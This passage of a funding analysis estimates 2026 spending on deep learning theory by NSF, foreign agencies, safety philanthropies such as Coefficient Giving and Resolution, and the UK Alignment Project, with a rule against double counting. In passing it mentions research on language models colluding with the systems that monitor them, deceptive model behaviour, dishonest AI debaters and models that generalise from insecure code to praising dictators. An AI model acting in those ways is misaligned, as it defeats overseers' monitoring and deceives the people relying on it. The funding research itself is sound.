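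New awards fell sharply anyway. NSF had made 5,684 by 19 August 2026, so Ross's comparison in June to the pace of 1973, when NSF made only about 1,700, proved too pessimistic. 文 (2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Nature*, gave an expected total of about 6,100 for the year, 46 percent below the average for 2021 to 2024. Quinn found that NSF had made 6,200 awards by mid-September and that its total obligations were $6.3 billion, down from $8.1 billion a year earlier.

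The White House had held back part of the money. Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, attributes most of the planned decline to $1 billion withheld for a project called Grand Research Challenges. A later *New York Times* report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), put the amount at $1.4 billion, about a fifth of NSF's main research budget. NSF can still spend its 2026 appropriation until September 2027, so some of this money may still fund research.

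NSF has also moved away from funding many grants in yearly instalments. Staff told *Nature* that they now mostly have to pay the full amount at the start. A three-year grant of $600,000 would once have used $200,000 of the first year's budget and now uses all $600,000, so the same budget starts fewer projects. NSF has also been paying off the remaining instalments on older grants.

This partly explains why politicians disagreed about the same year. Republicans on the House Science Committee said in June that NSF's total funding was in line with previous years, while Democrats objected to the slowdown in grants. Paying in advance can keep total obligations up while new projects decline. This had already happened in 2025. By Ross's count, NSF spent its full budget that year, but the projects it started were worth only about $6 billion, more than 25 percent less than the year before. By September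 2026, though, total obligations were also well down, which made the Republican argument hard to sustain.

New awards in mathematical sciences fell by more than 30 percent, a somewhat smaller drop than at NSF as a whole. Theory spending falls more slowly than new awards because older grants continue. If all grants last four years, each year's new awards are a quarter of the total. New awards were about 23 percent below the 2021–2024 average in 2025 and 46 percent below it in 2026, so the annualized total would be about 17 percent lower after two years. Applying that reduction to ordinary theory grants lowers their range from $10–25 million to about $8–21 million.

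Congress has not settled NSF's budget for fiscal 2027. The House bill would cut it by 20 percent, to $7 billion, of which $6.4 billion would go to research (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*). Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase in November (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026. NSF expects to make over 30 percent fewer grants in mathematics in fiscal 2027, subject to what Congress decides. A generous budget in 2026 didn't prevent a fall in awards, so the Senate's proposed increase is weak evidence that theory grants will recover.

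### Europe, Canada and China

The figures for other countries are even rougher. Each is an assumed number of active theory grants multiplied by a typical grant size, so it can be trusted only to within an order of magnitude.

The European Research Council's standard individual grants provide up to €1.5 million to €2.5 million over five years, depending on the researcher's career stage. With 10 to 30 active grants on deep learning theory, averaging €400,000 a year each, the council spends €4 million to €12 million a year. National agencies might add €2 million to €6 million, including Germany's labelled programme, SPP 2298. The European total is about $7 million to $20 million a year. The council publishes grant abstracts and amounts, so the method used for NSF's records would work for its grants too. National agencies are the largest gap in the European figure because their records are in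 separate databases and several languages.

Canada gives many researchers modest, long-running grants for a general programme of work. If 30 to 60 theorists each receive C$50,000 to C$100,000 a year from public sources, the total is about $1 million to $4 million. These grants often aren't tied to a specific project, so it is hard to tell how much of a researcher's money pays for theory. Canada also funds AI professorships through its national AI strategy, which could raise the total.

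China's main public source is the National Natural Science Foundation of China. One of its common grants is worth around 500,000 yuan over four years. Between 200 and 800 active theory grants of that size would cost 25 million to 100 million yuan a year, or about $4 million to $14 million. The number of grants is the weakest assumption in the whole estimate. The estimate also leaves out money from ministries, provinces and state laboratories. Salaries and student stipends are lower in China than in the United States, so the dollar figure understates how much research the money supports.

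### Adding up the unlabelled money

The ranges below are for 2026, in millions of dollars. Asterisks mark budgets that depend on an assumed sum or period. The figures exclude free time on public computing facilities.

| Source | Yearly budget | Theory share | Theory money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF ordinary grants | 636 (all NSF spending on AI, 2024) | 2–5%, before deductions | 8–21 |
| NSF AI institutes, 2025 round | 20* | 5–14% | 1.0–2.7 |
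| NSF mathematics institutes | 15* | 1–5% | 0.1–0.7 |
| DARPA's AI Quantified | 10* | 20–60% | 2–6 |
| Other US defence research | 6* | 25–100% | 1.5–6 |
| Europe | – | – | 7–20 |
| Canada | – | – | 1–4 |
| China | – | – | 4–14 |
| **Total** | | | **25–74** |

The American programmes supply about half of the total in both the low and high estimates. Even the low estimate is about five times the year's funding from programmes with deep learning in their titles, so the result depends far more on ordinary grants.

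The safer range for the total runs from the sum of the low figures to the sum of the high ones, because the errors in those figures are partly shared. Someone who defines theory broadly will choose a high share for every programme. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and this range would exaggerate the uncertainty.

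## From Timaeus to Resolution: what safety philanthropy spends on deep learning science

Philanthropists concerned about AI risk seem to have spent very little on deep learning theory before 2026. Most of the increase comes from a line of grants that began in 2023 with $143,000 for Timaeus, a small research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. It led to a $160 million grant in July 2026 for Resolution, which Timaeus's team helped to found. Only part of that grant will pay for research on how networks learn, and the size of that part is the largest uncertainty in the philanthropic total.

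### Timaeus and its first grants

Singular learning theory, which grew out of the work of the statistician Sumio Watanabe, starts from the fact that many different parameter settings can make a network compute the same function. Around some solutions the loss therefore stays low in many directions, while around others it rises quickly. The theory compares solutions by a quantity called free energy, where lower is better:

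F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss, and λ (the learning coefficient) is small when the surrounding region is flat. For example, a simple solution might have a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and a more complicated one a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. With little data, the simple solution has the lower free energy. Above about 43,000 examples, the complicated one does, because its small advantage in loss, multiplied by n, outweighs its larger λ. A learner that followed the formula would then switch to a different way of solving the task, which could make tests on an earlier version misleading.

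The formula describes an idealized Bayesian learner that weighs every parameter setting at once. Real networks follow a single path of small steps, so researchers must test whether these networks switch in the same way. Timaeus launched to do this testing and to pursue "developmental interpretability", the study of how structure forms inside a network as it trains.

Timaeus began as a planned six-month project. In August 2023 it received $143,000 through Manifund, a platform that gives individual donors called regrantors a budget to give away (Manifund, 2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, added $455,000 later that year. Both sources continued to support Timaeus in 2024. In 2025 it received two grants from Coefficient Giving, which Manifund puts at $2 million and $1.5 million.

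The funder's records confirm less than half of that $3.5 million. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) lists two grants in January 2025 that total $1,557,000, and Open Philanthropy's database gives the same sum. Manifund may have misstated the amounts of these two grants. It seems more likely that its $1.5 million is the January total, since the figures are so close, and that the $2 million came separately. The documented amount for 2025 is therefore $1.56 million, and the probable amount is about $3.56 million.

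The January money appears in two databases because Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pays for grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Adding the two records would count it twice. Both records describe the purpose as understanding how training data and network design determine the way models generalize, so these grants count entirely as deep learning science.

### How firm is the $160 million?

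In June 2026, members of Timaeus joined researchers from UK AISI's alignment team, which had run the British government's Alignment Project, to start a nonprofit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, previously UK AISI's chief scientist, leads it. In its launch announcement, Resolution aimed for 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years and hoped to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

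Coefficient Giving exceeded the top of that range within weeks. Pirate Wires (2026) reported the $160 million commitment on 10 July and quoted the funder's chief executive calling it their biggest technical AI safety grant yet. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation.

The headline figure combines $108 million of base funding with $52 million that Resolution says depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". The conditional part is about a third of the grant, and Resolution may well receive much of it, because it plans to hire quickly and spend heavily on AI models that help with the research. But a slow year of hiring could delay or reduce the payments, so the low estimate here includes only the base funding.

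The base also includes what Resolution calls a small regranting budget, for outside alignment research and for shared services that the field depends on. If the budget were 5 percent of the base, it would be $5.4 million, more than Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus in 2025. A regrant to another theory group could be counted twice, once in Resolution's grant and once in the recipient's income, so the estimate below counts regranted money only at Resolution.

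Resolution's announcement doesn't state the grant's duration, so its annual amount is unknown. Coefficient Giving's other large grants are a guide to its likely length. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

Resolution's hiring plans allow a rough check. Suppose it starts with 20 people, grows steadily to 60 over two years, and spends $600,000 a year per person, including office costs. That figure is generous, but Resolution says it pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities. Staff would cost $48 million over the first two years and $36 million in the third, a total of $84 million, which would leave $24 million of the base for computing and regrants. A fourth year at the same size would bring the total staff cost to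 $120 million, more than the entire base.

Three years is therefore the most reasonable assumption, though two is possible if computing costs are high. The base alone comes to $36 million a year over three years, and the full $160 million comes to $80 million a year over two.

### How much of Resolution is deep learning science?

Resolution plans to work on several approaches to alignment at once, hoping that at least one succeeds. Its launch announcement lists five areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, heuristic arguments, game theory and personas. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving listed six, with complexity theory, agent foundations and philosophy in place of heuristic arguments and game theory. The interview was recorded on 29 June (Reed, 2026), before Resolution announced the grant, so the plans may have changed since.

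| Area | What researchers study | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning theory | How training shapes what a network learns | Yes | Yes |
| Personas | Linked traits in a model's behaviour, and how training changes them | No | Yes |
| Heuristic arguments | Formal explanations of what a network computes | No | Yes |
| Scalable oversight and complexity theory | How weaker judges can supervise stronger AI systems | No | No |
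| Game theory and agent foundations | How idealized agents reason and interact | No | No |
| Philosophy | Conceptual questions about alignment | No | No |

Learning theory belongs in the count. Resolution includes singular learning theory, other deep learning theory and computational mechanics under learning theory, and UK AISI defines the field as the study of how training dynamics and inductive biases shape generalization.

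Scalable oversight is also mathematical and has the same purpose, but it is a different subject. In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human picks the winner. Irving described experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI with people in place of the AI systems. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. This is an important problem for supervising very capable systems, but the experiments didn't involve a neural network.

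The two subjects are harder to separate in Resolution's plans. A debate might have a safe equilibrium, where neither system gains by lying, but training might never reach it. Learning theory could help predict whether it will, and Resolution gives this as a reason to put the two subjects in one organisation. A researcher working on that question could fairly describe the work as belonging to either subject.

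Personas are harder to classify. When researchers train a model to write insecure code, it sometimes starts to praise dictators too, apparently because the training data link one kind of bad behaviour with others. Resolution's *Thousand-dimensional structure* proposes to find such structure as it emerges in early training and to control it through later stages. Finding the structure is deep learning science, but controlling it is closer to designing a model's character, so personas appear only in the high estimate.

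Heuristic arguments are also a borderline case. Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, describes their aim as formalizing mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and automating the search for them, which fits the part of the definition about how networks represent information. The survey treats asymptotic guarantees separately. These are proofs that a safety procedure works in the limit, given enough data, training time and network capacity. Resolution wants to prove such guarantees by making assumptions about training instead of explaining it, so they are not counted here.

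If every area receives the same amount, the low share is one-sixth, or about 17 percent, for learning theory alone on Irving's list. Adding personas gives the middle share of one-third. The high share is 60 percent, for learning theory, personas and heuristic arguments together on the five-area list.

Equal division is a weak assumption, and Irving said that the areas need not be the same size. Four of the seven founders named in the launch announcement came from Timaeus, which suggests that learning theory could receive more than a sixth. But Irving leads the organisation and is best known for work on scalable oversight. Research directors who have not yet joined will also influence the split.

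Manifund's article credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million. That percentage is a judgement about who deserves credit for Resolution, so it can't show how Resolution will divide its budget. The article also calculates that early donors would have earned 53 times their money if charities sold shares. This treats the conditional money as certain, and counting only the base grant lowers the multiple to 36.

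Multiplying the shares by the annual amounts gives a range from $6 million a year (a sixth of $36 million) to $48 million a year (60 percent of $80 million). A middle case, in which Resolution receives half the conditional money, spends the grant over three years and devotes a third of it to deep learning science, gives about $15 million a year.

### Smaller grants for theory and generalization

Resolution names two other theoretical groups, Simplex and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and says both are growing. Simplex studies the internal states of language models using computational mechanics, a branch of physics about what a system must remember of the past to predict the future. ARC works mainly on heuristic arguments. The estimate assumes that each group spends $1.5 million to $4 million a year, since Timaeus's 2025 grants suggest what a small mathematical group costs. It counts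 Simplex in every case but ARC only in the high case, because it treats Resolution's work on heuristic arguments the same way.

University grants are easier to find but small. Longterm Wiki's *University of Maryland — Research on Neural Network Generalization* copies a record of a $350,000 grant over three years, about $117,000 a year, for Tom Goldstein's research on how networks generalize. The money came from a funding call meant to help researchers who had lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

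The University of Texas at Austin received $1,650,000 in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety* (2026). The grant's title is misleading, because the money is for computational complexity theory. The count therefore excludes it, along with Resolution's work in that area.

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records a larger award that month, of $2,587,634 over three years, to buy computing power for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory. The award has no visible connection to theory, but the laboratory can use it for any research related to AI safety, which could include controlled experiments on training. Coefficient Giving has given Ohio State University researchers over $800,000, according to TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), to study failures of generalization, unintended behaviour by AI agents, and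 language models that collude with the systems meant to monitor them. Only the work on generalization is relevant to this section.

Some of these awards may have come from Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for proposals, so adding the call's budget to them could count the same money twice. The estimate instead uses the call as a guide to the total. If the budget were split equally among the call's 21 research areas, each would receive $1.9 million, or about $1 million a year over two years. If three areas involved deep learning science, the figure would be $2.9 million a year. The low case includes only the Maryland grant, at $0.1 million.

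Coefficient Giving has also approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Those who join could choose deep learning theory, but they could equally choose game theory or software verification. Counting between zero and half of the grant as funding for deep learning theory seems fair, with a quarter as the middle case.

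Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, runs a programme called Science of Trustworthy AI, which counts as safety-motivated because it funds technical research on understanding and controlling risks from the most advanced AI systems. TDAI reports that awards in the 2026 call could reach $5 million or more. A separate call on interpretability offered $300,000 to $1 million, mostly for developing tools, specifically methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. The foundation's calls on new computing hardware and on predicting the behaviour of materials have no safety purpose and don't belong on either side of this comparison.

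A 2026 compilation of AI safety funders puts Schmidt Sciences' safety grants at $10 million in 2025 and $20 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is the compiler's guess, because the foundation had not published a total for the new round. If 10 to 30 percent of the money goes to deep learning science, the foundation spends $1 million to $6 million a year on it.

### From $9 million to more than $1 billion

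All of this is a small part of AI safety philanthropy, which has grown very quickly. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, estimated total AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit, $30 million that year. Even spread over three years, the grant comes to $10 million a year, more than the whole estimate. The estimate must therefore have left it out or defined safety much more narrowly.

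Coefficient Giving, the main funder, reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The compilation gives $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, about $50 million more than the funder's own figure. The compiler added up the public grants from two of its funds, Navigating Transformative AI and a broader fund for global catastrophic risks, and found 226. Navigating Transformative AI also pays for AI governance and policy, as TDAI notes, which probably explains much of the difference. The compiler had no total for Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants, so the true figure under this wider definition could be higher. The compilation's estimate for 2026 is $1 billion,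 in line with the funder's own forecast.

Adding the compilation's other ten funders brings the totals to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. The second total is much less reliable. For example, the compiler estimated $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, by doubling the growth in its reported lifetime giving over the first half of 2026. One or two large gifts in those months would distort the estimate. Some funders also give to each other, and the compiler did not remove the overlaps.

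Most of this money pays for work other than deep learning science. Redwood Research, which has a $70 million grant, is known for studying AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to deceive its developers. Epoch AI tracks the progress and economics of AI. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists $23.6 million over two years for a programme that trains new safety researchers, though the site marks the entry as having failed a source check. The three grants total about $162 million, roughly the size of Resolution's, and little of it is likely to pay for research on how networks learn.

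This pattern is old. Coefficient Giving writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) that it at first mainly supported talent pipelines and early-stage research centres because the field was so small. The training programme that became MATS received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of a few students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.

A shortage of theory organisations has probably held spending down too. A funder can't easily give $50 million to a group of ten people, and Resolution argued at its launch that no large alignment organisation focused on theory. It also pointed to a shortage of experienced researchers who could found new organisations, and admitted that its own hiring might make that shortage worse. Low spending on deep learning science is therefore weak evidence that funders consider it unimportant.

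Resolution has raised the share, but not by much. Deep learning science accounts for $18 million to $96 million of its grant over the grant's full life, or about 2 to 10 percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Dividing Resolution's yearly amount by the $1 billion would understate the share, because the $1 billion includes commitments that span several years.

### An estimate for 2026

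The table covers the calendar year, in millions of dollars. It includes six months of Resolution's grant and four months of the grant for Tsimerman's institute, on the assumption that the institute's grant will last two years from September. It spreads Timaeus's 2025 grants over 2025 and 2026.

| Source | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 3.0 | 7.4 | 24.0 |
| Timaeus's 2025 grants | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
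| Simplex and ARC | 1.5 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| Coefficient Giving's university grants | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Tsimerman's institute | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Other philanthropic funders | 0 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| **Total** | **6** | **18** | **46** |

The row for other funders assumes that up to 2 percent of the roughly $145 million they gave in 2025 pays for deep learning science in 2026. The only evidence for this percentage is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $455,000 for Timaeus, about 1.5 percent of its AI safety giving in 2023. In the low case, the row is zero because these funders may already be paying for Simplex or ARC.

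Almost all of this money falls within the middle boundary, which includes theory grants inside wider programmes. Only the Timaeus and Maryland grants have descriptions that clearly mention the theory of how networks learn or generalize, so labelled philanthropic funding on the safety side was about $1 million to $2 million in 2026.

The middle estimate rises to about $24 million a year, with a range of $9 million to $70 million, if it includes a full year of Resolution and of Tsimerman's institute and excludes the old Timaeus grants. Actual spending in 2026 is probably below the table's middle figure, which assumes that Resolution spends at an even rate, because Resolution spent its first months hiring and did not yet have a full staff.

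## The UK Alignment Project and other grants that both sides can count

The estimate of philanthropic spending leaves out the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that UK AISI runs with money from governments, companies and philanthropies. The same grant can therefore appear in several organisations' totals, including those of ordinary science funders. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme can also be counted twice, by NSF and by the safety philanthropy that paid for part of it.

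### £27 million available or £27 million awarded?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The early backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and two British public research funders, UKRI and ARIA. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government and others joined in February 2026, and the total rose by £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI announced its first 60 awards at the same time, chosen from more than 800 applications.

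The total value of those 60 awards is unclear. The British government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, described the £27 million as "now available" and promised a second round in the summer, which suggests that some of the money was still unspent. According to a later web page, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million, and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The coalition may have moved the second round's money into the first, or whoever updated the page may have confused the size of the fund with the total awarded.

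Sixty awards would average £250,000 if they came from the original £15 million, and £450,000 if they came from £27 million. Both averages are well within the project's range of £50,000 to £1 million, so the range doesn't rule out either total. The awards are therefore probably worth between £15 million and £27 million in total.

Some of the Alignment Project's funding may not be cash. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), researchers could request computing credits from Amazon and other providers, and companies could receive venture capital in exchange for shares. The venture capital isn't a grant in the usual sense, because investors may get their money back.

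The £27 million is also a sum of separate contributions rather than a single fund. Each recipient signs an agreement with one or more of the funders, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. The contributors' own accounts therefore probably include the same money.

### How much goes to learning theory?

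Public announcements describe nine of the 60 projects. UK AISI chose three to show the range of the portfolio. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* covers two more, and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) summarises the other four, which are Canadian.

Two of the nine clearly study how networks learn. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing Energy Conserving Descent, an alternative to the algorithms that usually adjust a network's parameters. The usual algorithms make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The new algorithm should reach solutions according to a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. Yonatan Kahn at the University of Toronto will train networks on simulated data from particle physics. Kahn knows the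 quantities that generated the data, so he can check whether a network has learned them and how its performance changes with scale.

Two more projects are borderline. Ben Van Roy at Stanford plans a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, which may or may not add much to the understanding of neural networks in particular. Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta will study whether further training can reliably correct bad behaviour in a system already in use. The other five projects concern game theory, economic incentives, human preferences, rare failures and a new design for a safer AI system.

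That makes the share 22 percent, or 44 percent with the borderline cases. But nine projects are a small sample, and even if they were drawn at random, two out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3 to 60 percent. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists learning theory among at least eleven priority areas. As another rough guide, an equal split between eleven areas would give learning theory 9 percent.

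The estimate below assumes that the projects started in March 2026 and spend evenly over time. It uses an exchange rate of $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, which it announced as $7.5 million.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total awarded | £15M | £21M | £27M |
| Average length | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Share for learning theory | 9% | 22% | 44% |
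| **Learning theory in 2026** | **$0.8M** | **$3.5M** | **$13M** |

The middle figure may be too high because the shares are based on the number of projects rather than the money awarded. Kahn's award is C$165,000 for a year, or roughly £90,000, far below the average for the whole fund. Knowing the budgets of all 60 projects would improve this estimate most.

### One award in four totals

Kong's award, also C$165,000, shows how a single grant can be counted more than once. Kong's own institute, Amii (2026), announced it along with a colleague's award. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, announced it as part of a C$1 million commitment to AI safety, and UK AISI includes it among its 60 awards. The money came from the Canadian government, which pays for the CIFAR programme (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*).

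The government's payment is probably an agreement for AI safety research that runs from November 2024 to March 2029, listed in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. The agreement is worth C$27 million, a sum unrelated to the Alignment Project's total of £27 million, and most of the Canadian money pays for other work.

CIFAR's C$1 million doesn't match the total for its four awards either. That total is C$660,000 for the first year, or C$1.32 million if every project gets a second year. C$660,000 is the safer figure until CIFAR extends the awards.

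OpenAI's contribution could also be counted more than once. The company reported the amount in dollars and the British government reported it in pounds, so someone compiling a list carelessly could include both. The accounts of Renaissance Philanthropy, a coalition member that helps administer the grant, could add a third entry.

Duplicate entries don't always show the same amount. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives $16,604,737 for a set of grants from 2022, and Open Philanthropy gives $15,700,072 for what is plainly the same set. Good Ventures names at least one recipient, Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion, whom Open Philanthropy doesn't list in the same category, so one page probably includes later additions. A program that removes duplicates only when the amounts are identical would count both entries, for a total of $32.3 million.

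Recipients' fundraising totals are another source of error. The research nonprofit FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund, which passes on other donors' money. Adding FAR.AI's total to a count that already includes those funders' grants would count some of the same money twice.

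### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme of research into AI systems with strong safety guarantees. It ran the programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would regrant the money to researchers. If NSF spent the full budget, $15 million of it was NSF's own money.

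The programme's $20 million budget already includes Open Philanthropy's grant, so adding the two to get $25 million counts the grant twice. The overlap is easy to miss because NSF described the full $10.9 million it announced for 11 projects as an NSF investment, although it also named its partners.

We can't tell which projects Open Philanthropy paid for. NSF made the award decisions itself and let its partners only observe the reviews. It also required every recipient to acknowledge both NSF and its partners, so the acknowledgements don't show whose money a project received. If NSF spread Open Philanthropy's $5 million evenly over the programme, about $2.7 million of the $10.9 million for these projects came from Open Philanthropy. If NSF spent it all on these projects, Open Philanthropy paid for almost half.

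Very little of the programme is deep learning theory. Most of the 11 projects concern robots, vehicles, power grids and other systems that act in the physical world. A Harvard project on mathematical assurances for generative AI and a Wisconsin project on recognising unfamiliar data come closest to theory, but neither is mainly about why networks learn what they learn. Counting between zero and two of the 11 projects as theory gives a share of 0 to 18 percent. If the $20 million lasts three and a half years on average, theory gets at most about $1 million a year, of which Open Philanthropy's quarter is about $0.3 million.

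NSF's contribution is already counted on the mainstream side, because the earlier estimate for ordinary grants started from all of NSF's AI spending.

Some of these awards were still running in 2026. GrantEngine, a website that republishes grant records, lists one worth up to $400,000 that ends in July 2027 and funds tests of methods on small self-driving cars. Its number, 2612141, appears to come from a 2026 application, two years after the programme's last deadline. The grant holder most likely changed university, as with Lee's early-career award.

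### A rule for counting the money once

These duplicates all come from recording the same money at different points on its way to the researcher. The following steps remove them:

1. For each grant, record the original payer, any intermediaries and the final recipient, along with the dates and the amount in its original currency.
2. Match the records that describe the same money. Award numbers are the best evidence, followed by project titles and dates.
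3. Count the money once, at the original payer. Use the totals from intermediaries and recipients only to find payers missing from the list.
4. Classify the grant by the payer's reason for giving it. If mainstream and safety-motivated funders both paid for the same awards, put them in a separate shared class.
5. Apply the theory share to the final recipient's project, since the payer's original gift may cover much else.

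The table shows the first four steps applied to five sums, in millions of US dollars, assuming that NSF spent its full budget and that a Canadian dollar is worth 72 US cents.

| Original payer | Intermediary | Final recipient | Sum of announcements | Counted once | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | NSF | Universities in the NSF programme | 10.0 | 5.0 | Shared |
| NSF | None | The same universities | 15.0 | 15.0 | Shared |
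| OpenAI | Alignment Project | Research teams | 15.0 | 7.5 | Shared |
| Canadian government | CIFAR | Four Canadian teams | 1.2 | 0.5 | Shared |
| Good Ventures | None | Timaeus | 3.1 | 1.6 | Safety-motivated |
| **Total** | | | **44.3** | **29.6** | |

Adding up the announcements overstates the money by half. The Timaeus row covers the January 2025 grants, which two databases list.

Regranting is harder to count when the intermediary keeps some of the money. Suppose a foundation gives a nonprofit $10 million, and the nonprofit spends $8 million on its own staff and regrants $2 million to a university. The total is still $10 million, entered as separate rows of $8 million and $2 million. If only the university studies deep learning theory, only the $2 million counts as theory funding. Resolution's regranting budget needs to be split the same way once its recipients are known.

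The shared class matters because assigning its grants to one side is an arbitrary choice that can change the result. Suppose mainstream funding totals $20 million, safety-motivated funding $10 million and shared grants $5 million. The ratio of mainstream to safety-motivated funding is 2.5 if the shared grants count as mainstream and 1.3 if they count as safety-motivated. Reporting the $5 million separately lets readers see how much the ratio depends on that choice.

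The Alignment Project belongs in the shared class even though its purpose is plainly safety. UKRI is a mainstream science funder, and a total for British research councils could include its contribution. ARIA's contribution might overlap with the agency's own £59 million AI safety programme, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* mentions. Only OpenAI's £5.6 million and CIFAR's C$1 million have clear published amounts, which leaves about £21 million that the rule can't assign to particular funders. Some of it could already be in the estimate for Schmidt Sciences. The practical solution is to count the fund once, as a pool, and leave its backers' contributions out of their own totals where the amounts are known.

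### Academics with both kinds of funding

Ganguli leads the Simons Foundation's Physics of Learning collaboration, shares an Alignment Project award, and received money in Open Philanthropy's 2022 round for interpretability research. These are three separate grants, so each counts once, even though they all name the same person.

Ganguli may be unusual in receiving safety-motivated funding while leading a mainstream programme. The announcements list 11 researchers on Alignment Project awards, and the Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy lists include 11 from the 2022 round. Ganguli appears in both groups, so there are 21 people in total, and only he also leads a programme in the labelled mainstream count. But most mainstream theorists are team members or hold ordinary grants, so a comparison of leaders will miss them.

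The Canadian awards suggest that the overlap is much larger. Three of the four recipients, Kong, Bei Jiang and Zhijing Jin, hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are professorships under the country's general AI strategy. The proportion with mainstream support is therefore 75 percent here, compared with about 5 percent in the other comparison. Both samples are too small to give a good estimate for the whole field, but the higher figure is probably closer, because university researchers usually need several sources of money and UK AISI allows co-funding as long as applicants declare it.

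A better comparison would search for every investigator on the 60 awards in the databases of NSF, the European Research Council and other public funders. It should record when each grant ran, because a mainstream grant that ended in 2018 is weak evidence of overlap in 2026. The list of investigators would also help avoid counting someone with two grants twice in the headcount.

### Relabelling research as safety work

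When academics can apply to both mainstream and safety-motivated funders, some will describe existing research in whatever terms the funder prefers. This is honest if the work is relevant to both funders' goals, but it can make safety spending appear to grow when the amount of research stays the same.

Suppose mainstream funders spend $20 million and safety funders spend $10 million. A science agency then reclassifies $2 million of its existing grants as AI safety. The totals become $18 million and $12 million, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, even though the research hasn't changed. If the agency also keeps those grants in its basic science total, the combined figure rises from $30 million to $32 million because $2 million is counted twice.

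Changing the definition of safety research has a similar effect. Transformer counted about $12 million from Open Philanthropy for technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the Alignment Project's launch. Open Philanthropy's own figure for 2024, $168 million, is 14 times as large because it covers technical safety, security and training. Comparing Transformer's figure for 2024 with Open Philanthropy's for 2025 would show a large increase, mostly because the definition changed.

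A new grant can also fund research that would have been paid for anyway, so it adds only its amount minus what other funders would have given to the same work. If a safety funder gives $300,000 for a project that NSF would otherwise have supported in full, the project gains nothing. The field still gains if NSF spends its $300,000 on another theorist, but not if it spends the money on robotics. The fall in NSF awards makes this replacement less likely in 2026. A safety grant may now save a project that would otherwise have ended, which adds research even though total spending on theory doesn't rise.

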